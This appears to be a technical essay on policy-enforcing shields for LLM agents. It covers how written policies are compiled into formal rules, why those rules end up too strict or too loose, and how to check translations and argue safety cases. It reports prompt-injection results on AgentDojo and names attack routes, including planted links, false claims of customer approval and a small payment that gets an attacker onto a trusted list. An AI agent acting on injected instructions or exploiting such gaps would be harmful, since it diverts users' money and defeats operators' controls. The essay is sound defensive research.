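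In functional-safety engineering, which deals with protective devices such as emergency shutdown systems, the international standard IEC 61508 calls a failure safe if it tends to trigger the protection needlessly, and dangerous if it stops the protection from working when needed. A needless shutdown counts as safe because the engineers have already established that the plant is safe when it stops. Builders of shields rarely establish that refusing a tool call is safe.

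Some wrongful blocks would cost the customer more than a phone call. The airline policy allows a customer to cancel within 24 hours of booking. When Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge recorded calls, it wrongly declared four cancellations ineligible, although the customers had booked only 23 hours earlier. If a shield made this mistake, the customer would have one hour to get it overruled before losing the right to cancel, unless another ground applied. The block would then cost the price of a ticket. If *B* is 500 and *H* is still 5,000, the threshold rises from 0.4% to 9%.

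In medicine, the harm from wrongly blocking an action (*B*) can exceed the harm from wrongly permitting one (*H*). Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used a language model to translate the medical-records policy from Hong and colleagues' study into Cedar, a language for access rules. One clause lets the agent mark an order as urgent only if the user has said it is urgent. Mondl and colleagues replaced an earlier version of the corresponding rule that blocked urgent orders even when the user had authorised them. Wrongly permitting the word "urgent" might move a routine blood test up the queue, whereas wrongly blocking it might delay treatment.

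Another rule in the same set blocks any order whose stated priority is not "stat", the hospital term for immediate. The researchers copied it from Hong and colleagues' software because the written policy contains nothing like it. The rule fired 280 times when the researchers replayed recorded sessions. Under the two rules together, a routine order can pass only if it states no priority.

A rule that is too strict can also block the whole session instead of one action, as in the retail deadlock that would have stopped every customer from authenticating. The medical policy tells the agent to stop after a tool error, report it, and propose safe next steps. The compiled rule, which fired 346 times, blocks every tool call while the last tool result is an error. Unless something other than a successful call clears the error, one failed look-up would end the agent's work for that patient. A neighbouring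 rule avoids this deadlock because, when a search returns several patients, it blocks everything except another patient search, which is the action that resolves the problem.

Massacci gives a physical example of a deadlock from Lappeenranta in Finland, where an attack cut off a heating system's internet connection. The heaters kept rebooting to restore the connection until the heating shut down. Residents went through a freezing week before manual disconnection ended the loop.

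### Shields that people switch off or loosen

Wrongful blocks can also leave an operator without the protection of the rest of the shield. *Parallax* (2026), which proposes an architecture that separates an agent's reasoning from its power to act, argues that blocked legitimate actions motivate users to disable the safety layer, as happened with overly aggressive antivirus software. Mondl and colleagues report the same tendency among developers and describe the friction as a critical challenge in their field testing. Neither paper measures how often people do this, so the risk is plausible but its size is unknown.

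A stricter rule could do more harm than good if it makes the operator even slightly more likely to switch the whole shield off. Suppose a shield prevents 50 violations a year and a stricter rule would prevent one more. If the added annoyance raises the chance that the operator switches the shield off for the year by more than about two percentage points, the stricter rule increases the expected number of violations. The stricter rule also blocks legitimate work, which this calculation doesn't count.

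People can also respond by loosening the rule that annoys them, as Yu and colleagues did with their first banking policy. It required the user to confirm each change in a separate message. Legitimate tasks failed because AgentDojo's tasks consist of a single instruction, which gives the user no chance to confirm. Working only from runs without an attack, the researchers replaced the clause with a requirement that the user's own messages ask for the change.

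The new rule let through the diverted payments described earlier. The confirmation rule would presumably have stopped those payments, since nobody could have confirmed them, though it would have stopped the legitimate ones too. The researchers could see from their results that the confirmation rule was too strict, but the gap in its replacement appeared only under attack.

### Which errors survive in use

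Saltzer and Schroeder expected this difference in visibility. They wrote that a mistake that causes refusals is safe because "it will be quickly detected", whereas one that allows access "may go unnoticed in normal use". People who correct a specification in response to complaints will therefore tend to fix its over-restrictive errors first. Suppose a specification starts with ten errors of each kind, and each month the operator finds and fixes half of the remaining over-restrictive errors but only 5% of the under-restrictive ones. After six months, there are probably no over-restrictive errors left, but about seven under-restrictive ones remain, each allowing something the policy forbids.

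With the specification in which most of the rules were inert, the office assistant in AgentDojo completed 87.5% of its legitimate tasks, the same as with no shield, and attacks succeeded about as often. An operator who watched only for complaints would have noticed nothing wrong. With the repaired specification, no attack succeeded, but the assistant completed only 65.0% of its legitimate tasks, so complaints would have begun after the repair.

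Refusals are also easier to review, because each one leaves a log entry. Yu and colleagues' airline and retail replays produced 109 refusals, few enough for Claude to examine one by one, and that review exposed the faulty basic-economy rule. Wrongful permissions aren't listed separately, so a reviewer looking for the 40 violations in the shielded retail tests would have had to go through 582 executed changes.

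Errors may last longest when the only person who sees them benefits from them. A user may notice that 37 emails have vanished, and a diverted payment appears on a bank statement, but a customer who persuades the agent to send a refund to a different card has no reason to report it.

Wrongful blocks can also go unnoticed. A basic-economy customer who is told that an upgrade is against the rules may believe it and not complain. The refusal then looks like any correct one in the log, and all 15 of those refusals were correct under Yu and colleagues' hand-written rules. Complaints reveal only the wrongful blocks that customers recognise as errors, which are fewer than Saltzer and Schroeder's argument suggests.

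### Measured trade-offs

Yu and colleagues measured how their shield affected legitimate tasks by running them without any attack in all four AgentDojo settings. The last column gives the change in percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval.

| Assistant | Attacks that succeed, without → with shield | Legitimate tasks completed, without → with shield | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace messaging (Slack) | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% | −76.2 (−90.5 to −57.1) |
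| Office | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% | −22.5 (−37.5 to −7.5) |
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% | −8.3 (−20.8 to +2.1) |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% | −5.0 (−20.0 to +10.0) |

They attribute the spread to how often legitimate work involves a target the agent found by reading. Most of the rules check whether the user named the recipient, web address or file the agent is about to act on. Bank customers usually name the person they want to pay, or have paid them before. A messaging assistant might have to summarise an article a colleague posted and send it to the team, which the rule can't distinguish from following an attacker's link. Travel fits the explanation less well. Its one refusal in the runs without an attack came from the list of verbs that omits "add", and more of its legitimate work would probably have been blocked if its calendar rule had been as strict as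 the clause it was based on.

Yu and colleagues fitted this explanation to the four settings after seeing the results and have not used it to predict the result in a fifth. They also point out that adjusting the existing rule would not help, because the rule cannot distinguish a legitimate target found by reading from a planted one.

A shield can prevent an agent from completing a task even when it follows the written policy correctly. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appears only in the bill itself. The shield blocks the payment, as the policy requires, because the user never named the payee and has never paid them. On the messaging assistant, the repaired rule is broader than the policy clause it translates, so some of the lost tasks there may come from translation. Yu and colleagues don't separate the losses by cause, so the fall in completed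 tasks can't be used to count over-restrictive errors.

#### The price of the last few attacks

Repairing the messaging assistant's inert rules cut executed attacks from 15 of 105 tests to none, but it also cut legitimate task success from 57.1% to 14.3%. These results, combined with the earlier losses of 20 for a lost task and 5,000 for a successful attack, determine how common attacks must be for each step to prevent more loss than it causes.

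| Step | Legitimate success lost | Attack success prevented | Pays if attackers target more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield → faulty specification | 33 points | 56 points | 0.24% of sessions |
| Faulty → repaired specification | 43 points | 14 points | 1.2% of sessions |

The repair sacrifices about five times as much legitimate work per attack prevented as the faulty shield did. An operator who expects an attack in one session in 1,000 would lose money by adding the shield or by repairing it, while one who expects an attack in one session in 20 would gain from doing both. These conclusions rest on invented prices and a benchmark with only 21 messaging tasks, but the calculation needs little data, and an operator could repeat it with real costs.

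Rules can be too strict and too loose at the same time, and improving the predicates they are written in can reduce both problems. Yu and colleagues also compiled the messaging policy with the smaller set of predicates they had written for banking. Attacks then succeeded in 18.1% of tests and the assistant completed only 28.6% of its legitimate tasks, both worse than with the faulty specification in the table. The banking predicates could not express where a web address or a link in a message had come from. Better predicates reduced both the successful attacks and the failures on legitimate tasks.

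#### Two policies in the same shield

Palumbo and colleagues ran FORGE on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent and two sets of rules. The first, an information-flow policy from an earlier system called FIDES, forbids any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content and restricts where confidential data can go. The second, a provenance policy, checks whether the user asked for this kind of action and whether its particular target comes from the user or another trusted source. The table shows results for agents that also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

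| Defence added to the reminder | Legitimate tasks completed, no attack | Legitimate tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A language model picks the permitted tools in advance | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The two FORGE policies stop attacks about equally well. Their attack success rates are 0.3% and 0.2%, excluding attacks that the benchmark counted as successful even though the shield had blocked every call. The remaining successes involve only what the agent wrote in its final answer. The information-flow policy allows about half as much legitimate work as the provenance policy, and its extra strictness did not measurably improve safety on this benchmark. The provenance policy still reduces legitimate work by 21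 points compared with the reminder alone.

In runs without an attack, the agent usually failed the task after a refusal. It succeeded in 36 of the 151 runs where the provenance policy had refused something, and in 10 of 287 under the information-flow policy. In customer service, however, the same shield, FORGE, raised average task success across three frontier models from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail. For task-model pairs where it blocked at least one action, success rose by 31 and 8 points respectively. Hong and colleagues likewise found that their checks did not reduce task success.

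The difference probably comes from which calls the shield blocks. An airline agent would fail its task by cancelling an ineligible booking, so blocking that call gives it another chance. But when a messaging agent tries to post to a channel it has just read about, that call may be the whole task, so blocking it can prevent the agent from succeeding. Results from customer service are therefore weak evidence about assistants whose job is to act on what they read.

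#### Block rates without a measure of utility

Mondl and colleagues replayed their Cedar rules over recorded runs of the medical agent. In each of six conditions, the rules blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to write to a patient's record. Across all six, the rules blocked all 99 such runs with a hostile user and 253 of 259 with ordinary tasks.

The researchers attribute the high rates to their rules covering more of the policy than the 23 requirements that Hong and colleagues enforced. But wrongful blocks would raise the rate just as much, and a rule set that refused every write would have scored 100%. The study measured how much of the policy the rules covered but not whether the agent could still do its work, so its figures can't separate correct refusals from mistaken ones.

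There are reasons to suspect a mixture. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, both require the agent to restate the patient's identity and the user to confirm before any write. If the recorded tasks gave users no opportunity to confirm, these rules would block even a proper order, as Yu and colleagues' first banking policy did. A live agent might have asked for confirmation and then continued, but a replay can't show that.

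The Cedar rules may also be too loose in places. On ordinary tasks where the agent wrote its own web requests, they blocked 30.3% of all runs, while Hong and colleagues' checks found violations in 39.0%. If both teams scored the same 300 runs, the Cedar rules failed to block at least 26 in which the narrower set of checks found violations.

### How defaults set the direction of error

Whether rules end up too strict or too loose depends largely on a choice that rule writers make before translating any clause. They can write prohibitions and allow everything else, or write permissions and refuse everything else. FORGE supports both designs, and Mondl and colleagues' rules begin with a line that allows every action. The same translation mistake can make the rules too loose under one design and too strict under the other.

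| Fault in the specification | Prohibitions, all else allowed | Permissions, all else refused |
|---|---|---|
| A clause is missing | A forbidden action passes | A permitted action is blocked |
| A rule's condition can never hold | A forbidden action passes | A permitted action is blocked |
| A rule leaves out one of its conditions | A permitted action is blocked | A forbidden action passes |

Omitted clauses and inert rules are hard to notice under the first design, which is a good reason to refuse by default. But the last row shows that a system that refuses everything it doesn't recognise can still be too loose. If a translator writes "allow cancellations" and forgets "unless a flight has been flown", the system will allow cancellations even after a flight has been flown.

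The shield also needs a default for missing facts. NOMOS's rule about basic economy is a prohibition, so it blocks a flight change only if the shield has a record that the booking is in basic economy. If the agent never looked up the booking, the record is missing and the call passes. Written as a precondition, the rule would require a record that the booking is in some other cabin, so a missing record would block the call until the agent looked it up. Yu and colleagues' compiler prefers preconditions for confirmations and authorisations for this reason. In the airline tests with Llama 3.3 70B, both violations that got past the shield were cases where the agent skipped the required reservation lookup.

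Small differences in wording decide which way a rule fails. Mondl and colleagues' two confirmation rules depend on the same entry in the session record, but one blocks a write *unless* the record shows a confirmation, and the other blocks it *if* the record shows that confirmation is lacking. The two rules fired equally often in the replay. If the session record were absent, the first would block every write and the second would block none, but a test in which the record is always present can't reveal this difference.

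An empty field can have the same effect as a missing fact. FORGE's provenance policy requires every destination of a message to come from a trusted source, so a message with no destination meets this requirement automatically. Palumbo and colleagues added a rule that blocks such a message if untrusted content has influenced it.

Massacci notes that organisations following an American government catalogue of security measures must choose between failing open and failing closed, but the catalogue doesn't explain how. The cost threshold is one way to choose for each tool. Looking up a flight's status does little harm if wrongly permitted, so the shield can allow it when facts are missing. Cancelling a booking can be expensive to undo, so the shield should wait for the facts, provided that the agent can get them before the customer's right to cancel runs out. Wrongly refusing a transfer to a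 human may strand a customer whom nobody else can help, while wrongly permitting one takes a few minutes of staff time, so transfers should stay available even when the rest of the shield has failed.

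## How to test whether a formal rule matches the written policy

A cautious default limits the harm from a mistranslation, but somebody still has to find the error. No procedure can determine with certainty whether formal rules match a written policy, so every available check uses a substitute, such as the list of tools, a second formalisation, recorded conversations, or a reader's judgment of particular tool calls. The substitute determines which errors the check can find.

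| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Errors it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Rules, list of tools | Contradictions, inert rules, conditions nothing can satisfy | Both directions, if the rule is defective in itself | Working rules with the wrong meaning; omitted clauses |
| Coverage | Policy clauses, rules | Clauses without a rule | Mostly under-restrictive | Clauses whose rule is wrong or guards too few tools |
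| Faithfulness | Policy clauses, rules | Rules that no clause supports | Mostly over-restrictive | Omitted clauses |
| Language-model critic | Policy text, rules | Written objections | Both | Misreadings that the critic shares |
| Solver cross-check | Two formalisations | A sequence of calls that only one of them permits | Both | Errors in both formalisations |
| Replay of successful conversations | Rules, recordings | How often each rule refuses each tool | Over-restrictive | Wrongly permitted calls; situations nobody recorded |
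| Test cases written from the policy | Rules, example calls with expected verdicts | Calls that get the wrong verdict | Both | Cases the author did not think of |
| Review of sampled calls | The shield's verdicts, policy text, conversations | Verdicts that a reader disputes | Both, if the sample includes permitted and refused calls | Rare cases; the reader's own misreadings |

The entries for coverage and faithfulness apply to specifications made up of prohibitions. If the rules are permissions and the shield refuses everything else, a missing rule makes the shield block too much, and an unsupported rule makes it permit too much.

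### Checks that never consult the policy

Static analysis needs neither the policy nor a language model, so it can run after every rule edit. NOMOS's checks for deadlocks and mismatched arguments are static analyses. Palumbo and colleagues describe other analyses, for Datalog rules, that detect contradictions between permissions and denials, find rules that a more general rule makes redundant, and determine when the shield would block a sensitive call.

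The last of these comes closest to testing the translation, because the policy's author can judge the answer. For the faulty airline rule, the answer would be that the shield blocks `update_reservation_flights` whenever the booking is in basic economy. An author who remembers that basic economy customers may change cabin would notice the missing exception. The other results are harder to interpret. In FORGE a denial overrides a permission, so an apparent contradiction may be the normal way to write "allowed unless". The analyses are also incomplete for some recursive rules, and Yu and colleagues point out that the FORGE paper doesn't report how often the analyses find a defect.

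Some systems also prove that their enforcement code matches a generated specification. In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a specification of the policy in Lean, then code that checks the agent's actions against each rule, and then a machine-checked proof that the code gives the verdict its rule requires. If the model misreads a clause, the specification and the code both contain the error, and the proof still succeeds. The proof can fail if the specification is impossible to satisfy, which static analysis also checks for, but it doesn't otherwise test the translation.

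A proof reduces how much a person has to read. Bhat and colleagues say that a person needs to compare only the specification with the policy, because the proof covers the code. On the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, a 30-billion-parameter agent scored 83.8% with the Lean-verified checks, 87.7% with Python checks that people had validated, and 32.2% with neither. The generated specification was good enough to be useful on that benchmark. But the score mainly reflects whether the agent reached the expected result, so it can miss a wrongly permitted call that did not affect the outcome.

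*SOTERIA*'s proofs are about the agent's plans, and they also take the policy specifications as given. The system does test its assumptions about tools. Each tool has a contract stating what its results will look like, and the monitor stops the run if a result breaks the contract, since the contract must then be wrong. This check can reveal a mistaken assumption about the booking software, but it can't reveal that a policy clause was misread.

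### Tracing clauses to rules and rules to clauses

Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking any translated policy for *coverage*, meaning that at least one rule represents each relevant requirement, and *faithfulness*, meaning that the requirements a rule is meant to encode justify it. They add that a failure may come from an ambiguity in the policy instead of a translation error, and that the rules need revision either way.

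A coverage check would have flagged the two airline and four retail sections from which NOMOS extracted nothing. It would have passed the retail confirmation clause because that clause has a rule, even though the rule does not guard the tool for changing a stored address. A stricter check lists every tool each clause applies to and requires a rule for each pair of clause and tool.

For *SOTERIA*, He and colleagues compared the specifications with the policy clause by clause and confirmed that every enforceable rule about changing records had at least one specification. The drafting and comparison together took a few hours for each of three benchmarks, which had 24, 33 and 41 formulas. While auditing the results, they corrected specifications that misstated the policy and added missing ones. They don't say how many, but even a careful comparison of a few dozen formulas seems to have left errors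 of both kinds.

Faithfulness is easier to check if each rule's source is recorded. Mondl and colleagues labelled every rule in their medical specification as coming either from the written policy or from Hong and colleagues' software. Of the 29 rules that blocked something in their replay, 14 came from the software. The researchers had added these to make the comparison with the earlier system fair. An operator who wants the shield to enforce the written policy would have to remove such rules or write them into the policy.

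Recording which clause a rule came from doesn't show that the rule represents the clause correctly. The basic-economy rule quotes its clause word for word and would pass a quick check of coverage and faithfulness. A reviewer would find the error only by asking what else the guarded tool does and whether another clause permits those other actions.

### A formal critic and a language-model critic

Mondl and colleagues automate part of this comparison. Google's Gemini 3 Pro drafts Cedar rules from the agent's instructions, the policy documents, and a schema that a program generates from the tool definitions. A formal critic built from Cedar's analysis tools then checks the syntax, compares the rules with the schema, and looks for conflicts and rules that have no effect. It returns any errors to Gemini for up to three further attempts. The schema check should catch a rule that refers to `recipient`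 when the tool's argument is called `recipients`.

The second critic is a smaller Gemini model that acts first as judge and then as verifier. It grades the draft against a rubric that includes whether the rules match the meaning of the original text. Only this critic can detect a well-formed rule that misstates its clause, but it can make the same kinds of mistakes as the generator, which is from the same model family.

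The paper doesn't report how many errors either critic caught. It is also inconsistent about what ends the loop. One passage requires the rules to pass both critics, but another mentions only a quality threshold in the formal critic's step. If the second passage is right, an objection about meaning might not stop a faulty specification. One accepted rule blocks every tool call after an error, which may trap the agent.

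Researchers could measure such a critic by planting errors in a sound specification. They could delete a condition, reverse an "if", or add a tool to a rule, and count how many changes the critic reports. Some errors would need to make the specification too strict and others too permissive, because a critic that notices every unjustified block might still overlook missing prohibitions.

### Comparing two formalisations with a solver

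If two translators formalise the same policy separately, a program can search for behaviour that one version permits and the other forbids. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to generate compliance tests for agents. The method would also work for a shield's specification.

One example is a manual for buying office hardware. A language model uses a passage of the manual to write a general model of the procedure, which states when each tool may run and what it changes. Separately, the language model writes checks for one scenario, such as a request for a monitor that is in stock. One check requires the agent to look at the inventory before assigning somebody to fetch the monitor, and another forbids a purchase order.

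Let *A* be the sequences of calls that the checks accept and *B* those that the procedural model accepts. A solver called Z3 searches in two directions, through sequences of up to 16 calls:

- The forward search looks for a sequence in *A* but not in *B*. If the checks had left out the ban on purchase orders, the solver could return a sequence that buys a second monitor. Such a result means that the checks are too loose or the procedural model is too strict.
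- The backward search takes each check in turn and looks for a sequence in *B* that passes every other check but fails this one. The check may then be too strict, or the procedural model too loose.

The solver can prove that the two versions disagree, but not which one misstates the manual. A language model decides which is wrong and proposes an edit, and the search starts again. Anand and colleagues allowed five rounds of repair. Of 703 generated test cases across six manuals, 297 passed both searches. The researchers inspected all 297 and removed 12 for faults such as a check that required one exact wording. They did not review the cases that remained in conflict.

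The inspectors found no case in which the model had hallucinated the same thing in both versions, which is encouraging, especially as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had written both. But if the inspectors misread a clause in the same way as the model, they would have missed the error. After a repair makes one version match the other, their agreement is no longer evidence from two separate readings, so a reviewer would learn more from how often the versions agreed before any repair.

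### Replaying recorded conversations

The replay that exposed the reversed telecom rule counts how often each compiled rule would have refused calls to each tool in conversations that the agent completed successfully without the shield. Most calls in these conversations are probably legitimate, so a rule that would have refused nearly all calls to a tool is suspect. NOMOS flags a rule-tool pair when the refusal rate reaches 90%.

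The telecom rule reached 95.9%. Yu and colleagues say they did not set the threshold at 100% because the two payment requests that the rule let through would then have cleared it. They therefore chose the threshold with one error already known, and it has caught only that error.

The test flagged nothing in the airline and retail rules. The highest refusal rates were 5 of 6 calls to the airline's booking tool (83%) and 31 of 43 to its flight-change tool (72%), mostly because the rules require a separate "yes" for each change. With only six recorded calls, the booking tool could have been flagged only if the rules had refused all six. One pairing had no recorded calls, so it received no verdict.

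The basic-economy rule accounted for 15 of those 43 flight-change calls, or 35%, which is well below the threshold. A rule that is wrong in only one situation will usually fall below it. The replay still helped because it produced a short list of refusals for somebody to read.

The rates have two further limits. The benchmark passes some conversations that contain violations, so success doesn't prove that every call was permitted. The replay also continues with the recorded conversation after each refusal, whereas a live agent would have reacted, so the rates don't predict how often a running shield would refuse.

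Testers can find wrongly permitted calls by replaying recordings of known violations, but not by replaying successful conversations. Yu and colleagues applied their repair for inert rules to the 59 tests in which an attack had got past the unrepaired rules. The repaired rules refused at least one of the attacker's calls in every test. This shows that the repair works against those attacks, but the rules may still permit other violations.

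Recordings can also expose a fault in the policy. Bhat and colleagues found that the telecom policy allowed the agent to add "at most 2GB" of data, while successful runs required exactly 2GB. They concluded that the policy was incomplete and added rules from the recordings, which helped raise the agent's score from 42.1% to 71.1%. But a rule that requires exactly 2GB is over-restrictive relative to the written policy. An operator who adds such a rule should also amend the policy, or the next reviewer will have to treat the rule as a mistranslation.

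Recordings contain only what agents happened to do, so developers also invent test cases. Yu and colleagues describe a system by Zwerdling and colleagues in which a language model invents examples of compliance and violation, then regenerates the rule's code until it passes tests based on them. The result is scored on 61 separate handwritten tests. Two examples would have exposed the basic-economy error, one that changed the flights and one that changed only the cabin. But whoever wrote them would have needed to notice both clauses, and a model that had misread the policy might not.

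### AWS Greenlight

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, introduced Greenlight, a commercial service of this kind, in December 2026. In its announcement, *亚马逊云科技推出Amazon Greenlight 让企业真正信任AI Agent* (PR Newswire), AWS says Greenlight rests on mathematical proof and promises that agents will always stay within set boundaries. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. A language model drafts rules from customer-selected material such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning flags conflicting rules and any path to a resource outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, the customer can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block. A gateway outside the agent then enforces the approved rules.

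In *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, Millward (2026) reports that an AWS executive promoted the service as a way for customers to state an agent's rules in everyday wording and have them enforced. Millward also reports that it looks for gaps in the rules, including combinations of permissions that together allow something unintended. Such a combination differs from a policy clause that the rules fail to express.

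CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), an article in a Chinese trade publication, quotes the analyst Frank Dickson on the limits that AWS's documentation acknowledges. The analysis assumes that tools accurately report their actions, so the proof does not cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value also does not cover another spelling. Dickson thinks the mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right.

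Greenlight therefore addresses translation only indirectly. Its preview of blocked calls can expose rules that are too strict, much as NOMOS's replay does, and a person has to approve each change. The preview is a weaker test if the model drafted the rule from the same logs, because a rule fitted to past calls will tend to permit them, including any that broke the policy. The proof compares the rules with one another and with the approved access, but the customer has to decide whether the rules express the policy.

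### When the check shares the error

A common-cause error has a single source that makes two supposedly separate safeguards fail together. Suppose two translators each misread 10 of 100 clauses. If their errors are independent, they will both misread about one clause, and comparing their work will expose the other 18 misreadings. But if misleading wording causes half of each translator's errors, both will misread the same five clauses in the same way, and the comparison will expose only the other ten misreadings.

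In NOMOS, for example, Yu and colleagues replayed the compiled airline rules and their own hand-written reference rules over the same conversations. The compiled rules refused 228 calls that changed a record, and the reference rules refused all of them too. Some of these refusals were over-restrictive errors that the comparison missed, because both rule sets wrongly forbid the same cabin changes. The comparison did help find over-permissive errors, because it listed calls that only the reference rules refused, including six for the airline.

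Majority voting, which NOMOS uses over five extractions, has a similar weakness. It removes chance misreadings, but if the policy's wording encourages a mistake, five readings by one model will tend to repeat it.

#### What the separate judge found

Claude Sonnet 4.5's review of the refusals from the replay revealed the misreading. It saw the full policy and the conversation but neither set of rules. It judged that 57 of the 109 refusals had blocked permitted calls. In 48 of these, it reached that judgment because it accepted one "yes" for several changes. Six were refusals to look up information before the customer had authenticated, and the recorded facts supported the shield. The last three were refusals of cabin upgrades, which the policy does permit. The researchers found the fourth refused upgrade, which Claude had wrongly upheld, by examining the rule's other refusals. Without the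 cabin-only changes, the unshielded airline agent's violation rate would have been 63.5% instead of 66.3%.

For the audit of the hand-written checker described earlier, Yu and colleagues drew, for each of the two policies, 30 calls that the checker had marked as violations and 50 that it had passed. Claude's agreement with the checker was close to chance both with the full policy (50.0%) and with only the clauses that the checker covers (51.6%). The researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

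κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The two results were −0.01 and 0.02, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Such figures cannot show which side was wrong, so the researchers went through the 77 disagreements over the covered clauses. When a disagreement depended on a fact, such as the booking time or the order's status, they recovered that fact mechanically from the recorded tool results.

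| Outcome | Number | Example or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrong about a fact | 30 | In seven cases it objected that flights might already have been flown, though all were in the future |
| Whether one "yes" covers several changes | 24 | The checker demands a new "yes" each time |
| Whether the agent listed the details before the "yes" | 19 | The checker does not test this |
| Checker wrong | 3 | A refund went to a card that had not paid for the order |
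| Unresolved | 1 | |

They did not settle the two questions of interpretation. For the number of confirmations, they reported their results under both readings. They attributed the 19 disputes over listing details to a requirement that no program can check reliably.

The three checker errors found in the sample of calls led the researchers to correct how the checker handled the retail refund and exchange clauses. This correction raised the measured violation rate from 27.7% to 30.8% without the shield and more than doubled it with the shield, from 3.3% to 6.9%.

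The audit could also have missed errors that Claude and the checker share, because the researchers examined the 77 disagreements but not the 82 calls on which the two agreed. A second judge helps most if it has different information and a different origin from the first, and if someone also examines a sample of the agreements.

### What a random sample can support

Suppose that a reviewer draws 60 permitted calls from ordinary traffic, independently and at random, and finds that the written policy permits them all. If the true error rate were *p*, the probability of this result would be

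(1 − *p*)⁶⁰

The chance of finding no errors in 60 sampled calls falls to 5% when the error rate *p* is 4.9%, so the reviewer can state with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of permitted calls in that traffic are errors. A single error among the 60 raises this limit to 7.7%. For larger samples with no errors, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so supporting a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases.

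The result applies only to the kind of call the reviewer sampled. A sample of permitted calls gives an upper bound on how often the rule allows calls that the policy forbids. Measuring wrongful refusals requires a separate sample of refused calls. A rarely used tool that can do great damage also needs its own sample, because 60 ordinary calls may include none to that tool.

It is easy to pick test calls that are not independent. Of the 15 calls that the basic-economy rule refused in the replay, 14 came from the same benchmark task, repeated or retried. Counting them as 15 separate cases would greatly overstate the evidence. Drawing one call from each of 60 unrelated conversations avoids most of this problem.

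The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If the reviewer catches only 70% of them, a clean sample of 60 supports a limit of about 7% instead of 5%. A reviewer who misreads a clause in the same way as the translator will not catch the error, however large the sample.

A sample of ordinary traffic does not represent the calls an attacker will make. Suppose ordinary traffic reaches a gap once in 10,000 calls. A sample of 60 will miss it more than 99% of the time, and the 5% limit will still be correct for ordinary traffic. But an attacker who discovers the gap can use it on every attempt.

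Attack tests don't restore the limit, because real attackers may use other attacks. In a second banking attack, Yu and colleagues made false claims about the facts their rules check, such as that the customer had approved the payment. In 144 tests no money reached the attacker's account, though in seven the agent sent a payment to somebody the customer already knew. They call this an internal stress test, not an independent attempt to break the system.

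They also describe an attack that none of their tests could cover. The banking policy treats anyone in the account's transaction history as trusted, so an attacker might first send the customer a small payment to appear there. AgentDojo's attacks can alter text in existing records but cannot create new ones, so running more of them would never expose this weakness. The flaw here is in the policy itself, but the same tests could miss a mistranslation for the same reason.

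A solver suits this problem better than a sample because it searches every sequence of calls up to its limit, including those that ordinary customers would never produce. It still needs a second statement of what the policy forbids, and it will miss any gap that this statement shares with the formal rule.

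## How a safety case should treat the risk of a wrong specification

Every check on a translation leaves some doubt, and whoever approves the airline agent for service has to decide whether that doubt is acceptable. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries justify such a decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A proof about a shield can support only part of that argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who wrote that whether a formal specification does something useful "is an issue which is not susceptible to mathematical argument". The rest of the case therefore needs other kinds of evidence.

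### Five claims about the airline agent

Suppose the operator wants to conclude that the agent's tool calls never do anything the airline wants to forbid. The conclusion depends on five claims.

| Claim | Suitable evidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| *Policy*: the written policy forbids what the operator wants forbidden | Review by the people responsible for fares and refunds | A route that the policy permits and the operator would reject, such as upgrading in order to change a flight |
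| *Translation*: the specification forbids everything the policy forbids | Clause-by-clause comparison, test cases, review of sampled calls | A forbidden baggage charge that the rules allow |
| *Facts*: the shield's facts are true | Comparison with booking records, tests of each predicate | A stored cabin class that no longer matches the booking |
| *Mediation*: every relevant call passes through the shield | An inventory of tools and connections, attempts to get round the shield | A second route into the booking software |
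| *Enforcement*: the shield blocks every call that breaks the specification | A machine-checked proof | A fault in the proof tools |

If the operator promises only that tool calls will comply with the written policy, the policy claim drops out and the other four remain.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) also requires a written justification for each step of a safety case, explaining why the supporting claims are enough to establish the conclusion. Writing one for the airline agent shows that the five claims cover neither what the agent promises in the chat nor duties that a refusal could breach, such as transferring a customer to a human. The conclusion therefore has to refer to tool calls and prohibitions, not compliance in general.

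A faulty case would claim that the agent complies with the airline's policy and offer only the enforcement proof as support. This equivocates on "complies", which means obeying the policy in the claim but obeying the rules compiled from it in the proof. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) includes equivocation in a checklist for developers. Its example is a case in which "uplift", the help an AI model gives to attackers, has a stricter meaning in the main claims than in the supporting claims. Writing "complies with the specification" wherever the proof is the evidence would remove the equivocation from the airline's case and let readers see that nothing connects the specification to the policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists the formal policy as part of the trusted computing base, which means that an error in the rules can undermine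 security just as a bug in the monitor can.

### Adding up the doubts

Let the doubt about a claim be the probability, in the assessor's judgement, that the claim is false. The probability that at least one of several claims is false is never more than the sum of their doubts, a result known as the union bound:

P(at least one claim is false) ≤ *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ

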